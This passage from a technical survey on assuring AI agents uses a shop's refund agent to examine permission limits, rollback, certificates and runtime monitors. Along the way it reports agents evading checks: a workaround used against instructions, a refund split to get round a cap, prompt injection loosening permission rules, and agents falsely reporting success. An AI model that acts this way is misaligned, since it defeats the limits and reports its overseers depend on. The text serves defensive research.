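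Short-lived credentials also limit how long an agent keeps its access. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action correctly from keeping privileges minimal throughout a task. The refund agent, for example, needs authority to pay only when it makes a payment. If the shop's software issued a ten-minute credential for a single order, a thief who copied it from the log that evening could not use it. A permanent credential for all orders would work until somebody noticed the theft.

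### Isolation and limits on spending

Isolation cuts an agent off from networks and data that its work doesn't require. The refund agent's machine might be able to reach only the order system, the payment service and the mail server. The shop can verify this by trying to reach other addresses from that machine. One such attempt would have revealed the unintended internet connection in Anthropic's security exercises.

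Data can still leave through a permitted route. The refund agent has to email customers, so it could paste one customer's address into a reply to another. Restricting it to the current customer's record would prevent this, unless its notes from earlier cases contain another customer's address. The shop would therefore also have to keep personal details out of the notes.

Spending limits restrict the total loss. With only the 200-dollar cap, an agent that used all of its 30,000 daily calls to issue refunds could pay out 6 million dollars. A daily limit of 10,000 dollars prevents that, and the proof is short. Let S be the total refunded so far today and L the limit. The payment service accepts a refund of x only if

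S + x ≤ L

and then adds x to S. The total starts at zero, and every accepted refund leaves it at or below L, so it can't exceed L in any sequence of requests.

The proof assumes that the service checks the total and updates it in a single step. If two requests for 200 dollars arrive together when the total is 9,800, a service that does this in separate steps may read 9,800 for both, accept both, and reach 10,200. The shop should therefore test the limit with simultaneous requests. A rate limit adds time to react. At ten refunds an hour, an agent paying 200 dollars each time would need five hours to reach the daily limit.

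Before release, the shop can show that the limit provides protection, but not that 10,000 dollars is the right amount. That amount covers about 167 refunds of 60 dollars, and honest customers may be owed more than that after Christmas. The number of refunds wrongly refused depends on the environment and can be measured only in operation.

### Restoring an earlier state

If the agent damages data, the shop can restore it from a saved copy. For the refund agent, the shop could copy the agent's notes every night to storage that the agent can't write to. To test the restore, staff corrupt the notes in a test system, interrupt the restore halfway, run it again and compare the restored notes with the originals. The test is informative because a restore works the same way however the notes became corrupted.

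Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, describes an incident where this would have been useful. The developers of an open-source agent reported that the agent found a way around the rules of its task environment, used this workaround despite an instruction not to, and saved it for later. Further rounds of automatic improvement then refined the workaround. The developers concluded that safe deployment requires, among other things, independent checks of stored data and a rollback that others can audit.

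Restoration can't undo effects outside the saved data. If the shop discovers on Friday night that Wednesday's note about the teapot has caused the agent to make mistakes, it can restore Tuesday night's copy, but it will lose about 6,000 notes, most of them harmless, and won't recover the 60 dollars for Friday's kettle. Someone also has to notice the problem first, which depends on checks during operation.

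### Permission rules that software can prove things about

A fixed rule checked at each tool call can do more than set a cap. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that places a checker between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool based on the details of the call. For the refund agent, a rule might allow a refund of at most 200 dollars on the order in the current case. The checker applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. It uses no language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same decision.

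Writing rules for every task by hand would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. This could let an attacker in. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and those instructions might fool the model that revises the rules. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, the solver checks whether

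A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

Revised rules take effect automatically if a solver shows that they allow no call the current rules forbid. Otherwise, they need approval. For example, lowering a refund limit from 200 dollars to 150 passes the check, but raising it to 250 fails because the solver finds a call, such as a refund of 201 dollars, that only the new rules allow. The agent's permitted actions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes the revisions.

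In experiments, Progent also reduced the share of attacks that succeeded. On AgentDojo, a set of injection attacks on office, banking and travel agents, the share fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and on ASB, another set, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. Those figures are for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5 percent with it.

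The proof holds for any model and any attack, but the 1.0 percent depends on the attacks in the test and on how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, so a shop can't assume the same rate for its own agent. In the main experiments, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver is a good defence against this only if someone sometimes refuses approval. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The work was manageable because only 6 percent of the updates were expansions.

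The checker also has to intercept every call and determine what it actually affects. Progent can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools, but then it can't check tools built into the agent. Zabolotnii tested a simple checker that compared the file path in a coding agent's request with a list of permitted places. The checker allowed all 12 cases in which a permitted path was a link to a forbidden file.

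Some fixed rules are too open-ended for exhaustive testing. Nobody can list every way to hide a password in code the way the shop can list every amount up to 1,000 dollars. Zabolotnii built a stricter checker to catch hidden passwords, among other things. After repairs, it stopped all 87 harmful changes in a set of 174 cases. Then a model from a different company, which had not been shown the checker, wrote 124 new cases, and 35 of their 79 harmful changes got through. Some of these misses came from flaws in the test or were outside the checker's remit, but it still missed 16 of the 62 harmful changes it should have caught.

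### Working out permissions automatically

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate an agent's permissions instead of asking a model to choose them. They start from OAuth scopes, which are named bundles of the operations a service offers. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it wants to use. MiniScope then finds the set of scopes that minimises

Σ cost(v) × x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if not, and the cost is the number of operations the scope allows. At least one chosen scope has to cover each planned operation.

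Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for all the operations together. Suppose the refund agent needs to read an order and a delivery record. The narrowest scope for the first might be "orders", which covers four operations, and the narrowest for the second might be "deliveries", which covers four others. Together they grant eight operations, but a single "returns" scope might cover both reads and grant only five. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one scope that can authorise them.

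Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. It added 1 to 6 percent to the running time. Commercial language models given the same job matched its answer 70 to 83 percent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 percent. The researchers also examined the official connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used for such services in 2025, and found six with more access than they needed for their functions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its permissions allowed 50 operations, including deleting emails, when 32 would have been enough.

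MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan requires, even if the plan is wrong. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to add "delete this email" to its plan, MiniScope asks the user to approve the smallest permission that allows the deletion, and the user has to refuse it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to answer these permission prompts for 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope also doesn't control how the agent uses a permission once the user has granted it, so an agent allowed to send email can still send it to the wrong person.

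The meaning of "minimal" is also open to question. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Counting operations is also a crude measure of danger, because a scope with one operation that deletes everything counts as smaller than a scope with five read-only operations. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures, but someone then has to decide how harmful each operation is.

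### Permissions that are wrong from the start

Even if the shop can prove that its software enforces a rule perfectly, the rule itself may be wrong. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can set permissions well by giving them 120 realistic tasks for a coding agent and asking which files the agent should be able to read, change or run. People had reviewed the correct answers, and software tested whether the agent could finish the task and whether an attack would succeed.

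Leading models often omitted permissions a task needed and granted others it didn't, including access to sensitive files. Making a model generally stricter or more generous therefore wouldn't solve the problem. More reasoning time only made each model more consistent in its own type of mistake. Splitting the job into two steps improved results. The model first worked through how it would carry out the task and listed every permission it might need, then reviewed each one and removed those it couldn't justify. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8 percent for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often for every model.

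These tasks involved files and commands, so the results may not carry over to refunds, but they are still a good reason to check any permissions a model sets for the refund agent. The two kinds of error also need different evidence, because inspection or a removal test can expose an unnecessary permission, but a missing one may go unnoticed until a live case needs it.

### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

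Suppose a customer wants a 600-dollar refund for a coffee machine. The payment service rejects the agent's request because it exceeds the cap on a single refund. The agent then sends three refunds of 200 dollars, which together defeat the cap's purpose. The agent can do this without a bad motive. After blocking a call, Progent by default sends the agent a message with instructions to try other tools or arguments and finish the task, and splitting the payment is an obvious way to do that.

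A cumulative limit fixes this case. If the payment service caps total refunds at 200 dollars per order, it rejects the second refund. A customer could still spread claims over several orders, so the shop might add a limit per customer, and then one per delivery address for people with several accounts. The shop can test each of these limits before deployment as thoroughly as the original cap, but they block only the combinations of refunds that someone anticipated.

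Rules over sequences of actions are more general. *AgentCap* (2026) uses prerequisites, which require an agent to gather certain information before it changes anything, and rules that stop an agent from holding two dangerous permissions at once. *AgentCap* fixed these rules before testing and used the same ones against every attack. For the refund agent, a rule might require that the agent has read the order and the policy, and that a photo has arrived, before the first payment. The checker has to track four yes-or-no facts about each case, which gives 16 possible states. With six kinds of call, there are 96 combinations of state and call, and the shop can test them all.

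Dangerous combinations of permissions can also involve several agents. If one of a shop's agents can change customers' bank details and another can issue refunds, a fraudster who tricks the first into changing a customer's details can receive that customer's refunds. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations at the design stage by analysing how different agents' permissions combine. The shop could then separate the permissions or require approval for refunds to changed bank details.

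A rule that checks only the agent's calls cannot cover the shop's whole policy. It can confirm that the agent opened the policy page, but not that the agent applied the policy correctly. Two customers may send equally convincing photos, one of their own broken kettle and one copied from the internet. If the agent makes the same calls with the same details for both, the rule has to allow both refunds or neither. Zabolotnii considers per-call permission a real guarantee but a limited one, because a permitted call may rest on outdated information.

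Evidence gathered before deployment covers only the settings on the day of the test. The bank may later release a new version of its interface, or a manager may raise the daily limit for Christmas and forget to lower it. The shop therefore has to prove that the settings haven't changed, or repeat the tests when they do. Repeating the tests takes little work because they don't involve the agent.

### Certificates issued before deployment

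Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, want to certify the whole agent before release. They start with an "operational envelope" that sets out what the agent may do, which subjects it may deal with, which safety properties must always hold, which regulations apply, and how independently it may act. They then generate test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. For each regulation, they generate at least one scenario in which the agent should apply it and one in which the agent should detect a violation. If a rule includes a numerical threshold, they add cases just above and below it.

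The certificate contains the envelope, the scenarios, the results, a verdict, the date and a digital signature. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of its scenarios is approved, one that passes 80 to 95 percent needs a person's approval, and one that passes less than 80 percent can't go live. No agent in the pilot study reached 95 percent. Tuan and Sanyal call the thresholds illustrative and have not compared them with real incident rates.

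The pilot gives limited support for the method. Scenarios from the ontology covered 48.3 percent of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for scenarios built around invented users. A plain request to a model covered about 41 percent, and a request that included the ontology's content as loose text covered about 45 percent. The ontology method's lead over these two requests could be due to chance. The certificate requires 95 percent coverage. When the researchers ran the scenarios on agents with 25 planted faults, the ontology method caught 40 percent of the faults and the others caught 48 to 57 percent, though the ontology method did better when different models wrote the scenarios. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform and designed the ontology and the list of requirements.

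Tuan and Sanyal also describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent that checked new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation showed that the cause was a setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names.

A single pass rate is a poor basis for approval, however. The refund agent could pass 95 percent of its scenarios and make a forbidden refund in each of the others. If live cases resembled the scenarios, that would mean 100 forbidden refunds a day. Zabolotnii demonstrates the problem with a rule that adds up weighted risk signals and blocks a change only if the total reaches a threshold. With weights and a threshold from one vendor's published example, the rule let through 56 of 63 changes it should have blocked. A rule that blocked a change if any check failed let none of them through. For yes-or-no signals, Zabolotnii proves that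 the two rules always agree only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that one failed check is enough to block a change. A certificate for the refund agent should likewise list scenarios the agent must never fail.

Under Tuan and Sanyal's rules, no part of the certificate outlives a change to the agent's code, model or ontology, because the signature covers all three and any change invalidates the whole document. This is too strict in one way, since a new model has no effect on a cap that the bank enforces. It is too lenient in another, because the signature doesn't cover the agent's memory. The note about the teapot would leave the refund agent's certificate formally valid while making its test results less relevant. The shop would do better to certify the parts separately:

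| Part of the certificate | The supplier replaces the model | The agent saves new notes | The payment service changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, limits and rules enforced outside the agent | Still valid | Still valid | Retest |
| Restoration procedure | Still valid | Still valid if the backup includes the notes | Retest anything that uses the service |
| Scenarios | Reusable | Reusable, with new cases about memory | Reusable after a review of the expected results |
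| Pass rate and verdict | Rerun | Less reliable as notes accumulate | Rerun |

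## Automatic checks on an agent's actions during operation

The refund cap and similar limits cover only the parts of the shop's policy that ordinary software can settle in advance. To check more of the policy, the shop can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the agent's actions against stated rules while the agent runs. Engineers call this runtime verification. A monitor examines only what the agent has done and is about to do, so it doesn't have to cover every case the agent might meet. It can still give wrong verdicts. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes monitoring as a supplement to checks before release.

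### From an event to a response

Suppose a customer reports a cracked kettle and the refund agent asks the payment service to refund 60 dollars. The monitor sits between the agent and its tools and handles the request in four steps:

1. It receives the event, which is a request to refund 60 dollars on a particular order.
2. It adds the event to the trajectory so far, which already contains the customer's email, the order search and the policy page.
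3. It evaluates each rule on the extended trajectory and returns "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided".
4. It allows the call, blocks it, pauses the case or hands the case over to a simpler safe procedure.

The payment service's reply is also an event, so the monitor goes through the same steps again.

A rule can be undecided because it depends on something that hasn't happened yet. If the agent must write to the customer within an hour of a refund, the rule stays undecided until the agent writes or the hour ends. The monitor can usually set a timer and let the agent continue. A rule can also be undecided because information is missing, for example when the system that stores customers' photos doesn't respond. The monitor then has no grounds for allowing a payment, so the shop needs a response other than letting the agent continue.

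### A rule for one call and a rule for a sequence

Here are two rules for the refund agent, where o is an order and x an amount in dollars:

Rule 1: always [ refund(o, x) → x ≤ 200 ]

Rule 2: always [ refund(o, x) and damage(o) → earlier photo(o) ]

"Always" means at every event in the trajectory, and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". "Earlier" means the event happened at a previous point in the same case. The monitor can check Rule 1 from the call alone, but for Rule 2 it must also record whether a photo has arrived.

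The teapot refund on Wednesday and the kettle refund on Friday both satisfy Rule 1. Rule 2 would have stopped Wednesday's payment, so the agent would have had no successful refund to save in its notes and copy on Friday.

According to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), which deals with agents in defence staff work, a single tool call rarely breaks a rule by itself. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks compliance with the EU's data protection law over a stream of events, because compliance can't be expressed as checks on single messages. Most existing defences for agents check one call or one prompt at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). It proposes using MonPoly, an existing monitoring program that accepts rules about the order and timing of events,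 so that developers don't have to write a new monitor for each agent.

Rules about the sequence of an agent's actions can be too strict. Mohammadi added a rule to the simulated support desk that required the agent to use its tools in a fixed sequence. The rule caught all 50 planted faults in which the agent looked up the customer's order again instead of reading the policy, and it raised no false alarms on 100 clean scripted runs. But when a language model ran the desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed. Some of those runs may have contained real faults that the other rules couldn't detect, but an agent can also reach a correct result through a different sequence of steps.

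Rule 2 has another weakness. To apply it, the shop would probably use one model to decide whether a claim is about damage and another to decide whether an attachment is a suitable photo, and both would make mistakes. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate an upper bound on the chance of a violation when detectors can err, without assuming that their errors are independent. For example, suppose the first model fails to recognise 2 percent of damage claims without photos, and the second wrongly reports a photo in 3 percent of them. Then at most 5 percent of such claims can get past Rule 2, whether or not the two models err on the same ones.

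### Handing over to a safe procedure

When the monitor blocks a call, the agent keeps running and may try something else. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes an alternative from control engineering, the Simplex architecture. Normally, a capable but hard-to-verify controller runs the system, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour.

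For the refund agent, the simpler procedure could be a script that acknowledges the customer's message, pays nothing and puts the case in a queue for staff. The script is ordinary software, so the shop can test it thoroughly before release. But it has to check which steps the agent has already completed. If the monitor switches to the script after the agent has paid the customer but before it has replied, a message promising to look into the refund would be wrong, and staff might pay the customer again.

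The monitor also has to act in time. The shop can't count on recovering a refund, so the monitor has to check it before the payment goes through. The monitor can check the agent's new notes overnight, because the shop can restore an earlier copy.

### Fixed rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that a monitor can enforce. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, take a predefined action, or have the model re-examine its plan.

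The checks took about 1 to 3 milliseconds each, while the agents' tasks took about 10 to 25 seconds. With hand-written rules, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the result doesn't show how the rules would handle risks that weren't described in advance.

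The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write the rules. Of the actions that o1's rules flagged for the household robot, 96 percent were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the hazards. Some rules were too broad, including one meant to prevent unsafe pouring that banned all pouring, even watering a plant. Others were too narrow, such as a rule about lit candles that didn't check whether the robot was holding one.

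Mohammadi found a similar limit with eight fixed rules for the support desk. The rules caught every planted fault of four types but none of two other types. One of the missed types was an invented promise in the reply to the customer, which none of the rules checked.

### Predicting a violation

A monitor can also try to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system earlier called Pro2Guard, describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They count how often one situation follows another in recorded runs. The estimated probability of staying safe from situation s is then

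S(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × S(s′)

where P(s′ | s) is the chance that s′ comes next. S is 0 once the agent has broken the rule and 1 once it has finished safely. The monitor intervenes when S falls below a threshold.

Suppose the refund agent's records include damage claims submitted without photos. After finding the order, the agent opens the policy in 85 percent of these cases and pays immediately in the rest. Once it has opened the policy, it asks for a photo 99 percent of the time and otherwise pays. The probability of staying safe is 0.85 × 0.99, or about 0.84, before the agent opens the policy and 0.99 afterward. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would interrupt every such case as soon as the agent found the order, although 84 percent would have ended safely. With a threshold of 0.8, it would intervene only after the agent had already made a forbidden payment.

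Experiments by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues show the same trade-off. In a driving simulator, the monitor's false-alarm rate on safe runs was 0 percent at a threshold of 0.3, 75 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7. At 0.3, it warned of a violation up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but in one scenario only 0.01 seconds ahead.

A monitor's effect depends on both its threshold and what it does when it intervenes. Without a monitor, a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini completed 59.4 percent of tasks and had unsafe outcomes in 40.6 percent. At a threshold of 0.9, stopping the agent reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.6 percent, but the agent completed only 10.4 percent of tasks. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it revise its plan, unsafe outcomes occurred in 14.1 percent of tasks and the agent completed 47.7 percent.

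Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. By their own analysis, a formal guarantee would take between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the setting. They also collected all the runs beforehand and did not update the model during monitoring. This is a serious limitation for an agent with memory. Wednesday's note made the refund agent more likely to pay without a photo, but on Friday this kind of monitor would still be using the frequencies from before the note.

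### A second model as judge

A language model can also judge another agent's actions. It reads the policy and the trajectory, so it can check conditions that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether a customer's claims match the order record.

Anthropic uses this approach in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, model-based classifiers approve or reject the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic had recorded cases in which agents went beyond what users intended, including one in which an agent deleted code branches after misreading an instruction. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, several subscription plans use auto mode by default.

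The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's measurements of the two-stage system. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls, while both stages together wrongly flagged 0.4 percent. But among 52 real actions that had gone too far, the share missed rose from 6.6 percent with the first stage alone to 17 percent with both. With so few examples, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

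The miss rate also depends heavily on the cases. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports a test in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11 percent. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises another test, which deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. In that test, auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. The shop therefore can't assume that an error rate from someone else's test applies to refunds.

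A judge may also miss an error even when it has the whole trajectory. Mohammadi planted one of four invented sentences in the support desk's replies. A judge told to check every step caught one of the sentences all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. One reply included a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records, and the judge passed it with 92 percent confidence. Taking a majority vote of three judgments tripled the time without measurable improvement, because the judge usually repeated its mistakes.

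Judges are slow compared with other checks. *MCAIR* (2026) reports about 1 to 3 seconds per judgment. If the refund agent had to wait two seconds before each of its 15 calls, each case would take 30 seconds longer. Checking only the refund request would add two seconds. *MCAIR* instead uses a small classifier that examines the model's internal activity in less than a millisecond, but a shop that rents its model usually has no access to that activity.

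*NEXUS* (2026) compares a fast structured monitor with GPT-4o as a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares how well a small statistical classifier and judges detect agents that wrongly report success. The table lists their results with the others. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, where 1 is the best possible.

| Check | Source | Measured errors | Delay |
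|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | Mohammadi | Missed 33% of planted faults, no false alarms in 100 clean runs | Negligible |
| Judge checking each step | Mohammadi | Missed 14% of planted faults, no false alarms in 100 clean runs | About 10 s per run |
| Prediction at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | False alarms on 0%, 75% and 100% of safe runs | About 100 ms |
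| Structured monitor | *NEXUS* | F1 of 0.88 | 0.2 ms |
| GPT-4o as judge | *NEXUS* | F1 of 0.96 | About 1,200 ms |
| Statistical classifier flagging 10% of runs | *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Missed 28% of false successes, and half its flags were false alarms | About 1 ms |
| Best judge flagging 10% of runs | *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Missed 87% of false successes | About 4,000 ms |

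These studies used different tasks and faults, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same source. Judges did better than the faster method in two of the studies and much worse in the third. The shop could use fixed rules for everything it can state precisely and a judge for the remaining refund decisions.

### Gates that no score can offset

A shop with several checks has to combine their results. It could use a weighted score like the vendor's example that Zabolotnii tested, which has weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks an action when the total reaches 0.6. Suppose the shop assigned these weights, in order, to a missing photo, an earlier refund on the same order and a recently changed bank account. A refund that lacked only the photo would score 0.45 and go through. A second refund on the same order, with a photo but paid to a recently changed account, would score 0.55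 and also go through.

Zabolotnii proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules for how evidence changes what an agent may do. It turns each mandatory check into a gate that returns pass, fail or unknown. An action may proceed only if

g_1 = g_2 = … = g_n = pass

A failure or an unknown result on any gate blocks the action, however good the results on the other gates. Scores can still be used to help decide which cases need more attention, but not to authorise an action.

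An action has to pass at least six checks before the agent takes it. The action has to be within the agent's limits, the information it relies on has to be current, and the record of events has to be complete. The component that carries out the task has to be suitable for it. If the action needs human review, a qualified reviewer has to be available in time. Any earlier failure in the case has to be resolved.

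If the shop's photo store doesn't respond, the gate for photos returns "unknown". The agent can retry a limited number of times. After that, the case must wait, go to a person or stop. An approval applies only to the version of the action the reviewer saw. If the agent changes a refund from $60 to $90 after approval, it needs a new approval.

In Zabolotnii's 174 constructed coding cases, the vendor's score admitted 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked, while the gates admitted none. But the score's poor result came from its settings. Of the 114 combinations of weights and thresholds that Zabolotnii tried afterwards, 30 gave the same decision as the gates in every case.

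The gates also needed repairs. In the first run, they admitted 7 of the 24 changes that should have gone to a human reviewer.

On the 124 cases that another company's model wrote, the tuned score admitted the same 35 of 79 harmful changes as the gates. No rule for combining detector results can act on a fault that every detector misses. For example, if the shop has no check for photos reused from earlier claims, a refund based on such a photo will pass every gate.

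Further tests examined the parts of the contract that track a case over time. The full contract took the expected step in all 18 hand-written sequences. A version with only the gates' current results did so in 12, and a version that kept old checks and approvals after something had changed did so in 13. But in a separate test with 72 attempted actions, the contract did no better than another program that tracked the same information. The advantage therefore seems to come from tracking versions, approvals and reviewers, which a shop could do without this particular contract.

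All these cases are synthetic. The study doesn't show that the contract makes deployed agents safer, and it doesn't measure the downsides of blocking. For example, if the photo store failed for an hour, every honest customer with a damage claim would have to wait.

### Three harmful calls among 30,000

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose 3 of the refund agent's 30,000 daily calls are harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones:

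| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Harmless calls | 300 | 29,697 | 29,997 |

On an average day, the shop gets about 300 false alarms and fewer than 3 true ones, so only about one flag in 112 is correct. In general, if h is the share of calls that are harmful, s the share of harmful calls that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless calls that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

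s × h / (s × h + f × (1 − h))

Catching all three harmful calls would hardly help, since only one flag in 101 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 11,000. A small test can't establish such a low rate. Mohammadi notes that a judge with no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a false-alarm rate of 3.6 percent. At that rate, nearly half of the judge's flags could be wrong if 5 percent of all runs were faulty.

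At the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode, the shop would get about 120 false alarms and 2.5 true ones a day. The first stage alone would raise about 2,550 false alarms a day. A second check can therefore remove most false alarms, but the system then misses more harmful calls.

The shop can also check fewer calls. If all three harmful calls are refunds, and the agent requests one refund in each of its 2,000 cases, a monitor with the same error rates that checks only refunds would raise about 20 false alarms. About one flag in eight would be correct. The shop would need a separate check for other harms, such as an email that discloses another customer's address.

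The effect of a false alarm depends on the response. If the monitor blocks each flagged call, 300 false alarms could disrupt up to 15 percent of the day's cases. If people review the flagged calls, they will spend nearly all of their review time on harmless ones.

### What the shop can show before release

The shop can test much of the monitor before the agent handles live cases. It can submit a damage claim without a photo and confirm that Rule 2 blocks the refund. It can also switch the monitor off and confirm that the payment service refuses every refund. Neither test requires the shop to know how often the agent will misbehave.

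Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, show why the connection between a verdict and a response needs its own test. They used randomly generated conversations to study a food-ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic gate flagged none of the conversations. In a smaller batch, the gate had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

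The judge had detected many of the defects. It noted suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes made the gate fail, because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge. The judge also had only three scoring categories, which were the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it put 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under tone of voice. The developers could have found the missing connection before release by sending one known bad conversation through the whole system.

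Other claims about the monitor need operating evidence:

| Claim | Deployment evidence | Operating evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rule fires on known violations | Recorded and constructed cases | None needed while the rule and its inputs stay the same |
| A failure of the monitor blocks the payment | Deliberate crashes, timeouts and missing data | None needed while the connection stays the same |
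| The safe procedure takes over correctly | Handovers at each stage of a case | Whether staff deal with the queue in time |
| The monitor rarely interrupts honest customers | An estimate from past cases | Reviews of flags on live cases |
| The monitor misses few violations | The catch rate on planted faults | Audits of live cases that it didn't flag |
| Its error rates remain acceptable | None | Repeated measurements over time |

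Error rates can change because the customers, the agent or the monitor has changed. When Mohammadi updated the software that ran one of the judges, the judge's flag rates for four types of planted fault fell from 34–76 percent to 20–26 percent, although its model and written instructions stayed the same. A shop using this judge would have seen fewer flags and might have concluded that the agent had improved.

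### Estimating what the monitor misses

Staff can measure false alarms by reviewing the flags. Misses are harder to count, because by definition the monitor doesn't point them out.

One method is to audit a random sample of unflagged calls. In the example, the monitor misses 0.3 harmful calls a day among the 29,697 it doesn't flag, so staff would have to check about 100,000 unflagged calls to find one harmful call. If they checked 3,000 and found no harmful calls, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at about 30 missed calls a day, which is 100 times the true figure.

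Staff learn more from the audit if they concentrate on the riskiest cases. Suppose the shop has 100 unflagged damage refunds and 1,600 other unflagged cases. Staff check all 100 refunds and a random 40 of the other cases. To estimate the total number of misses, they count each miss in the first group once and each miss in the second 40 times, because each case checked there represents 40. They still need to sample the second group because the shop may be wrong about where the misses are.

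Auditors also miss defects. Two people working for Zhang and colleagues independently examined the same 80 conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so they found 16 between them. If their chances of finding each defect were independent, a standard estimate of the total is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations. The true total could be higher if some defects are hard for everyone to see.

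Another method is to insert known test cases. The shop takes recorded trajectories, plants a fault in each and mixes them with the live ones sent to the monitor. The agent isn't involved, so no money moves and no note enters its memory. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted faults, its estimated catch rate is 90 percent, with a plausible range of about 79 to 96 percent. Repeating the test each month would reveal a large decline in that rate.

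The shop should also send the monitor the clean version of each trajectory, to measure how often it raises false alarms. One small model that Mohammadi tested as a judge caught 99 percent of the planted faults but also flagged every clean run. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives −1 percentage point, which shows that the model did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

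Planted faults may also be easier to detect than real ones. A better judge from the same study caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a model running the support desk made this mistake on its own, the judge caught only 6 of 13. Unlike any of the planted cases, the seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution. The shop should therefore add real misses from its audits to its test cases.

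The two kinds of evidence can also be combined to estimate how many harmful calls the monitor missed. Suppose staff confirm 27 true alarms in ten days, and the monitor catches 90 percent of harmful calls. The estimated total is 27 / 0.9, or 30, so the monitor missed about three. If the catch rate could be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent, the estimate ranges from about one to seven missed calls.

Without confirmed alarms, the shop could try to correct the raw number of flags. Zhang and colleagues discuss a standard formula for this, which in the notation above is

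h = (share of calls flagged − f) / (s − f)

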